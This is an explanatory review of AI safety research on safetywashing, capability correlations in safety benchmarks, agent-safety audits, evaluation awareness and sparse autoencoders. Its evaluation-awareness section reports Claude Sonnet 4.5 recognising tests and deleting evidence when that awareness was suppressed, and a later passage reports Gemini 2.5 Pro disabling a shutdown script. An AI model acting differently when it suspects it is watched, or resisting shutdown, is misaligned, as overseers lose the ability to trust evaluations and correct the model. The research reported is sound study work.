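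The team tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model proposing solutions and a weaker one judging them. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no benefit. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but this is the kind of practical finding GPQA was meant to make possible.

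Their replacement tasks may not stay difficult for long either. The best model that Elasky and colleagues tried on ARC-AGI-2 solved 62.5% of the puzzles. Four months later, OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra, though the test conditions may have differed. Oversight researchers who study models' own mistakes need questions at the edge of what models can do, and developers want the same questions to measure progress.

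### Three charges and the evidence each needs

Critics can accuse safety work of speeding up capabilities, of not really being safety work, or of displacing better safety work, and any one of these can be true of a project without the others.

To show that safety work sped up capabilities, critics would need to know when the same advance would have arrived without it. For RLHF, the most useful evidence would be internal plans from other companies showing whether they were already working on something similar. It would also help to have customers choose between two versions of the same model, one trained by imitation and one with RLHF, with equal spending on human feedback. The present evidence makes some acceleration likely but doesn't show how much.

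Critics of GPQA would have to show that developers built something different in response to the scores, because measuring a model after training does not make it more capable. Developers had many other hard tests to aim at, so any acceleration from GPQA was probably small.

One possible criticism of RLHF is that it was mislabelled as safety work. To test this, we can ask whether it improved safety by more than a general gain in capability would explain. InstructGPT does fairly well on this test, because it was more truthful and less toxic than GPT-3 with the same design and size. But these are ordinary faults that the contractors who rated its outputs could see, so the improvement doesn't show whether RLHF would control a system whose mistakes they could not recognise.

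Christiano accepted this limit. He denied that progress on RLHF automatically meant progress on alignment, and *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* repeats his description of the method as a "basic solution" that should make harder problems easier to study. The charge is fair against anyone who presents a more helpful chatbot as evidence that alignment is nearly solved, but much less fair against the original research.

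GPQA scores largely follow general capability, so presenting a higher score as a safety gain would be safetywashing. OpenAI listed Astra's score under "Academic" and had a separate table for alignment, so it did not present the score as a safety gain.

*It displaced other safety work.* Nielsen makes this charge against alignment research in general. He argues that companies pay for alignment because it improves their products, so alignment work grows with them and comes to dominate the field. Work that companies have little reason to fund, such as better governance and defences against dangerous technologies, falls behind. He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

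His account of the incentives is plausible, but he gives no figures for the people or money diverted. He would also need to show that these researchers would otherwise have worked on governance or defence. Many are machine learning specialists, and some might have worked on capabilities instead. Career histories and the budgets of safety funders before and after 2022 would partly test this.

The later history of RLHF only partly supports him. Geoffrey Irving, who joined Christiano at OpenAI in 2017, planned from the start to move from RLHF to debate, and Elasky and colleagues now study debate as a way to give models more accurate rewards. Some of the harder work therefore grew out of RLHF, though it might have received more attention if RLHF had been less profitable.

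Displacement is less plausible for GPQA, because companies can test their latest models on the questions without stopping anyone else from using them. If a count showed that few oversight researchers used GPQA, the more likely reasons would be that models were too weak for it in 2023 and too strong for some study designs by 2026.

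## Safety benchmarks that measured general capability, 2020 to 2026

GPQA is one of many tests from safety research on which more capable models get higher scores. From 2020 onwards, researchers built benchmarks for qualities such as moral judgement, truthfulness and bias, usually with a plausible argument that each measured something other than capability. In 2024 Ren and colleagues checked these arguments against the scores of dozens of models. On around half of the benchmarks, scores closely tracked general capability.

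### Calculating a capabilities correlation

The calculation has three steps:

1. *Build a table.* Each row is a model and each column is a capability test, rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. *Score each model's capability.* Find the first principal component, which is a set of weights w, one for each test. Of all the sets whose squares add up to 1, it makes the models' weighted totals vary the most. If Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on test j, that model's capabilities score is Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ.
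3. *Compare two rankings.* Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, where higher always means safer. If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

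Here is an invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. Ranks are in brackets, with 5 the highest.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Honesty quiz | Refusing to help with scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −2 (1) | 45 (2) | 90 (5) |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.5 (2) | 40 (1) | 60 (1) |
| C | 50 | 70 | 0.5 (4) | 65 (4) | 85 (4) |
| D | 60 | 50 | 0 (3) | 55 (3) | 70 (2) |
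| E | 70 | 80 | 2 (5) | 80 (5) | 75 (3) |

Both capability tests have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model A is 20 points below average on each, so both of its rescaled scores are −1.41. Two positively correlated tests always get equal weights of 1/√2, so A's capabilities score is (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2 = −2.

On the honesty quiz, only A and B swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For scams, the differences in rank are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so Σd² is 22 and ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. A developer could probably raise its honesty score just by training a more capable model, but could not count on this to improve its score on scams.

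Ren and colleagues did the same with 26 chat models. They expressed correlations as percentages, so 0.9 would be 90%, and counted anything below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is about as closely related to capability as one capability test is to another.

### The results in 2024

These are some of the correlations for chat models in the December 2024 version of the paper:

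| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding a long passage | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when a question can't be answered from the text | −37.3% |
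| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The benchmarks at the top mostly test what a model knows or understands, while the last two test what it tends to do. A model needs knowledge to recognise that an action is wrong, but may take the action anyway. More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test because they more often repeated the answer the user preferred. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring a benchmark's correlation with general capability.

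Their results on robustness support the warning. Correlation with ordinary accuracy differed sharply between two kinds of difficult image that might seem to test the same property. It was 97.9% for unaltered photographs selected because classifiers found them hard, and −41.8% for images that an attacker had changed within the usual norm ball. Language models showed a similar split between jailbreaks and older collections of tricky text.

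A single benchmark can contain both kinds of test. The BBQ questions in the table leave out the information needed to answer them. A second set, included mainly for comparison, supplies that information and has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. In their clearest example of safetywashing, Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the second set as a safety metric.

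### Why the Brier score rewards accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A doctor using such a model would know when to check its advice.

There are two common ways to score this. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer and a(c) the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. The root mean squared calibration error is

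√E[(a(c) − c)²].

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. If we look only at whether the chosen answer was right, it splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))].

The Brier score has two parts. The first is the square of the calibration error, and the second, the refinement term, falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A lower Brier score is better, so a more accurate model can get a better score with no improvement in calibration.

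Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10.

Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Across language models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The Brier score can still help compare calibration methods on one model if the model's accuracy stays about the same. But a developer that used it to compare a new model with an older one could easily mistake better answers for better calibration.

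A model can score well on calibration error without being accurate. If it guesses at random on four-option questions and always reports 25% confidence, its calibration error is about zero. Developers also need to look at accuracy, but they shouldn't combine the two into one number and call it calibration.

### How much a high correlation proves

Ren and colleagues conclude from the high correlations that safety researchers should work on problems that remain or get worse as models become more capable, since developers will make progress on the others anyway. They connect this with Sutton's bitter lesson, that methods which exploit growing computation tend to overtake the rest.

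A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A hospital would want to know that a new model recommends fewer wrong doses, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues can accept this, because their claim is about where extra research is useful and what developers can fairly present as safety progress. Their conclusion is weaker if the improvement comes too late or stops too soon. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so even the best of them could fail half the questions.

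The correlation also doesn't prove that capability causes the improvement, since companies with the money to train large models may also spend more on safety training. Ren and colleagues partly address this with results for base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. Among base models, the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench, so safety training can't explain most of the pattern.

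The sample ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, and including such weak models makes high correlations easier to find. If almost any large model beats almost any tiny one, the correlation will be high even if capability explains little of the difference between two leading models. Choosing between those two would require a separate analysis of similar models.

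For scalable oversight, Ren and colleagues correlated capability with models' own accuracy on GPQA and QuALITY. Oversight experiments can also measure how much a method improves a supervisor's judgement, which these correlations don't cover. The correlations show that a model's raw score on these questions is a poor measure of safety, but not that the experiments measure only capability.

A simple remedy would be to test the same model before and after applying a safety method. Ren and colleagues considered this but doubted that researchers would keep doing it. Early studies of image corruption, for example, used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. Once a benchmark is popular, developers have a strong incentive to report whatever raises the score.

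"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" offers less evidence about how often safetywashing happens. It describes three ways the practice could arise: people assume that work by well-known safety researchers is safety work, companies want good publicity, and applicants present capabilities work as safety to win grants. All three are plausible, but the paper doesn't count cases of any of them or estimate how much research they diverted. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper, also had a stake in the results because he had helped create several of the benchmarks, including MACHIAVELLI, which came out well, and ETHICS, which did not.

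### Why a low correlation is not enough

Ren and colleagues say that a low capabilities correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero. Benchmarks that limit attackers to small perturbations within a norm ball are a less extreme example. Resistance to these perturbations is clearly distinct from ordinary accuracy, but the objection that real attackers can make larger changes still applies.

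A strongly negative correlation with general capability can be misleading too. The WMDP benchmark asks questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer of them correctly. For biology, the correlation was −87.5%. A developer can't use this benchmark to pass off a more capable model as a safer one, so Ren and colleagues consider it resistant to safetywashing. But a very weak model also looks safe on it because it knows so little.

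Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that MACHIAVELLI tests models in a setting unlike the one agents work in. The benchmark measures choices instead of moral knowledge, but the model picks from a short list of options in a story. A model working as an agent receives a stream of messages and files, can use many tools, and has to work out for itself what matters.

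Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. On a questionnaire, the model reads this directly and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent might find the same fact in one email, between messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would offer it a choice between copying itself and doing nothing. Its answer to the questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is open. Their objection is about construct validity, which a correlation with capabilities can't establish.

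Scores on newer tests of agents' tendencies can be almost uncorrelated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe models tested, while Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating and behaved much more safely. This supports the distinction between what a model knows and how it tends to act, at least for the models tested.

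*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, with how often attacks on them succeeded. The correlation was −0.47, so the models were generally harder to attack where they scored better. Removing each model's and each language's average weakened the correlation to −0.03, meaning that a model that did unusually well on the exam in one language was not noticeably harder to attack in that language. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who compared whole models, but it suggests that differences in exam performance alone don't explain the differences in safety.

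### The audits of 2026

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of "unsafe" labels that are right, with recall R, the share of unsafe records the model catches:

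F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A program that labels every record unsafe without reading it catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1, and its precision is the proportion p of records that are unsafe. Its F1 score is therefore 2p/(1 + p). In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so the program would score 1.054/1.527 = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than the program, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, barely more than the program. These low scores arise because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

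How closely R-Judge tracked general capability depended on the score used. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.76 for F1, but only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model clears. Whether R-Judge meets the standard of Ren and colleagues therefore depends on the score. Specificity had the weakest correlation of the three, but a program that labelled every record safe would score perfectly on it.

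Wang and colleagues nearly drew a wrong conclusion from a small sample. Among their first seven models, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Models that refused harmful tasks therefore seemed to raise more false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

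Even the result for 18 models was unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models were removed. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which reduces the role of chance, but several came from the same developers and so were not fully independent. Their very high correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but the moderate ones, such as the −37.3% for ambiguous BBQ questions, could change considerably with a different set of models.

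The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked them very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm and last for specificity on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect weakness, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among four benchmarks across twelve models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

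Disagreement alone doesn't discredit any of these benchmarks, because a model can resist hidden instructions in a web page but still help a user commit fraud, and a developer needs to know about both. AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate jailbreak test, at 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm captures that behaviour, but not that it measures safety in general. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and treat all their analyses as exploratory.

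The answer format can also change a model's safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats moved scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on several benchmarks. On sycophancy, models looked 19.6 points safer in the open-ended format. Part of this gap may come from the marking, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score combining four benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data were consistent with anything from 0 to 0.879. This estimate is too uncertain to support a decision about whether to release a model.

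Some safety scores measure a developer's filters instead of the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect safety scores because their developers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Customers who use the models through the same filters still benefit, but the scores don't show how the models would respond if a harmful prompt got through.

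A wider review found that most safety benchmarks cover a narrow part of the problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 of them:

- 81% tested only known risks that the designers had defined in advance;
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed;
- only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale;
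- 34% said which risks they left out.

A pass rate counts a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. It also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of harmful request by how common that kind is in real use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in the conversations Yu and colleagues used, so the estimates come to about 11 self-harm failures and 69 hate failures per million requests of all kinds. These estimates assume that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the benchmark, and they don't account for severity.

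### When the model recognises the test

A safety score can also reflect something other than safety or general capability. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on one of Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test made up of 100 invented situations in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, it worked for a company that had been sharing trade secrets with students. Emails revealed that an inspection was coming and that the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. The card reports that the model said in more than 80% of its answers that it seemed to be facing a test.

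The researchers then looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing its activity on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a real scenario and one a fictional scenario. Subtracting a pattern from the model's activity while it worked made the model less likely to mention being tested. With some patterns removed, the model also began to misbehave, for example by deleting the files in the trade secrets case. Removing most patterns produced misbehavior rates between 0% and 5%, and the highest rates were 8–9%.

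The intervention might have damaged the model. To check, the researchers removed ten random patterns of the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but they couldn't rule out that some of the chosen patterns also carried information about ethical behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also genuinely improved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further than the evidence in concluding that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness." In one test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 8% of the time when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. With only 100 prompts, those rates are too close to tell apart, so awareness of the test could explain much of the improvement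 there. But in a test of whether models would sabotage research, suppressing awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's rate only to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a third test, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

Outside observers were also divided. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that awareness of being tested was partly responsible for its low rates of deception. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thought it was not the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use and gave it no way to know it was being tested. Such situations are valuable for that reason, but they are hard to build for rare and extreme behaviour such as blackmail.

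Evaluators need to check separately whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, because a capabilities correlation compares a benchmark only with tests of capability and would not reveal this. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and the company wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

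In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

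## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a model's true features, 2022 to 2026

If a model may behave well only because it detects signs of a test, one response is to examine what happens inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2023 and 2024, much of the field concentrated on the sparse autoencoder, a tool based on the idea that a model has a list of true features and that understanding the model starts with recovering that list.

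### More concepts than neurons

At each layer, a language model represents every token, which is a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but most respond to several unrelated ones. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues put forward the superposition hypothesis, which offers an explanation. A network gives each concept a direction in the space of activations. Many directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, so the network can store far more concepts than it has neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

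x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

Here x is an activation made up of n numbers, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. There are many more than n features, but nearly all the strengths are zero in any one activation, because most features are irrelevant to a given input, such as a sentence about bread.

Some researchers hoped to find every direction and check them all for dangerous ones, a plan they called enumerative safety. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thinks this plan was why many people, perhaps most, were excited about sparse autoencoders.

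A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions from activations alone, without labels:

1. *Encode.* Compute z = ReLU(Ex + b), where E is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is called a latent.
2. *Decode.* Compute x̂ = Dz + c, which tries to rebuild x. Each column of D is the autoencoder's guess at the direction of one feature.
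3. *Train.* Adjust E, D, b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ| as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero, and a larger λ makes it stronger.

An invented network has two numbers per activation and three features: bread at (1, 0), music at (−0.5, 0.87) and law at (−0.5, −0.87). Its autoencoder has found these directions, uses them in both E and D, and has no offsets. For the activation (2, 0.1), the encoder computes 2 for bread, −0.91 for music and −1.09 for law. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so z = (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 0). The squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, and the total is 0.21.

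If bread and music both occur with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The autoencoder finds the right features but at half their strength, because their directions interfere. Two numbers can represent three features with little error only if the features seldom occur together.

Research on disentanglement had already shown that unlabelled data can't identify true factors without some built-in preference. Sparsity is one such preference. Suppose two features lie at right angles and only the first is present, with strength 2. On the true axes, the penalty is 2λ. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same activation needs two values of 1.41, so the penalty is 2.83λ.

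But the preference can also lead to a worse list of concepts with a lower training loss. If "red" and "car" lie at right angles and usually occur together, each with strength 1, two separate latents add 2λ to the loss, while a single latent for "red car" adds only 1.41λ.

### Scores without an answer key

Nobody had a list of a real model's true features to compare with the results. Researchers instead measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. One common score is

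explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Another score is the share of a model's skill at predicting text that survives when researchers replace its activations with the reconstructions.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) shows the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality in a small model. With λ at 2, about 100 of 131,072 latents were active at a time, and the reconstructions preserved 98.3% of the model's performance. With λ at 10, about 20 were active, and the reconstructions preserved 91.4%. A new design counted as an improvement if it had less error with the same number of active latents, or the same error with fewer.

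Researchers also tested whether the latents made sense to people. They showed a language model the texts that activated a latent most strongly, asked it to describe what the texts had in common, and checked whether the description predicted the latent's response to other texts.

In the same April 2024 updates, Anthropic's researchers admitted that their work on training had focused on lowering the loss, the main score, without addressing the fact that it wasn't their real objective. They warned that the connection between the loss and useful features was imperfect and might break down in larger autoencoders.

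### The rise of the tool

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which described many interpretable features extracted from a one-layer language model, including features for Arabic text and DNA sequences. Another group published similar work that year. In May 2024 Anthropic reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge whatever the subject.

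A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an autoencoder with 16 million latents that OpenAI had trained on activations from GPT-4. That August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, the abstract of a talk on the evidence for the tool, Nanda (2024) called it a big focus of recent work in the field.

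In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in all of mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Only some of the people in these positions worked on sparse autoencoders. The estimate leaves out students and part-time researchers, however, and the field was growing quickly.

Some people were sceptical from early on. A participant in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, from around the end of 2023, thought mechanistic interpretability was far from useful because it failed to explain much of models' performance. The participant found the first results from sparse autoencoders encouraging, but not enough. *EIS XIII*, a post criticising Anthropic's May 2024 work, led to an argument about whether confident claims had made the public and governments think interpretability was nearly solved. The post's author agreed that the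 researchers had been careful to list what remained to be done.

### Losing to simple methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that mattered to people regardless of their interest in sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's attempt to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which has the same form as a simple perceptron and takes a model's activation as its input.

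A linear probe can use every number in a model's activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a sparse probe, which uses only a few latents, to rely on the relevant concepts and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used one of four jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks. Some harmless test prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

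The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did very well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

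The linear probe was so close to perfect that the sparse probes had almost no room to improve on it. They could have matched it, however, and the team would have been content with a close result.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse probes had an advantage on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. When sparse probes were available alongside five ordinary methods, the practitioner chose a sparse probe for 14 tasks, and overall performance fell slightly.

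They had expected sparse probes to do better in difficult conditions. But there was no average improvement when they reduced the training data, made one answer much rarer than the other or corrupted some of the labels. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, ordinary logistic regression generally did better. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

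In a third study, Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen concept while still answering the user. Asking the model to do so worked better than strengthening a latent.

The autoencoders did help the DeepMind team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed clues like this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults.

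### Known features and random directions

Those experiments measured usefulness, whereas Korznikov and colleagues tested the original claim that sparse autoencoders find true features. They used artificial activations built from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined an average of 20 features out of 3,200. As in real models, some features were much more common than others. The most common appeared in about one in 16 activations, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

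All four designs tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a closely related design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. The 9% figure therefore doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders in general, but a good reconstruction score clearly didn't guarantee that an autoencoder had found the features.

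In the more realistic setting, even TopK mainly found the common features. This seriously limits enumerative safety, since a feature related to deception might appear very rarely. Real models may also differ from the artificial data, in which every feature had a random direction unrelated to the others.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on real activations while restricting some parts to random values. In one version, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. If the usual scores showed that an autoencoder had found meaningful features, these restricted versions should have done much worse:

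| Score | Full training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that the standard scores are poor evidence that the features are real, but ordinary autoencoders may still learn something meaningful. The restricted autoencoders still learned something, since a direction 37 degrees from its starting point can differ from it considerably and training could freely adjust the other parts.

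If a model had one true list of features and the method could find it, separate training runs should also produce the same list. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Researchers were still studying the problem in October 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* appeared with a subtitle stating that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

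### DeepMind's account of its mistake

Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. That December, the team explained what it thought had gone wrong. It had hoped that they could turn any activation into a readable list of concepts, which would have made much of interpretability easier. But in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether they could.

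During that time researchers improved the designs and showed that the method still worked on large models. The team could measure a fall in reconstruction error, but could not say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It learned much more from trying to detect harmful prompts or remove particular knowledge from a model. The team later thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work on proxy tasks like these.

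The team also announced a broader shift from its main goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would choose a problem that mattered for the safety of future AI, find a related task on a current model, and try the simplest methods first.

One of its examples concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found, without having to examine its activations, that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

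The team said it changed course mainly because newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and awareness of being tested. It also said that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing and that the errors of sparse autoencoders persisted. Even when Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, autoencoders did no better than the simple patterns that researchers subtracted from the model's activations.

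### Whether the tests were fair to the tool

Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, objected to the conclusion that DeepMind's team drew from its probes. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated an activation into human concepts might not produce better probes. The experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. If it doesn't, the failure shows a limit of interpretability in general, and a better autoencoder wouldn't fix it.

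This is a strong objection to relying on the probing experiment alone. The team partly accepted it and said it had become less sure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But one member replied that the experiment was only part of the evidence. Several other applications had failed, faults in the latents had accumulated, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. The member argued that good uses should have been easier to find if the tool were a major advance.

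Marks proposed a different kind of test. Suppose a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies relies partly on gender, and a researcher has no examples that separate gender from occupation. The researcher can't easily train the classifier to ignore gender, but can use a sparse autoencoder to look for latents that seem to represent gender and remove them. Marks and his colleagues had done this successfully, though deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too.

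He thought interpretability would be most valuable in harder cases of this kind, such as separating a model's own view of the right answer from its prediction of what a person wants to hear. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting better data as into interpretability. Neither had evidence that settled how common these cases would be.

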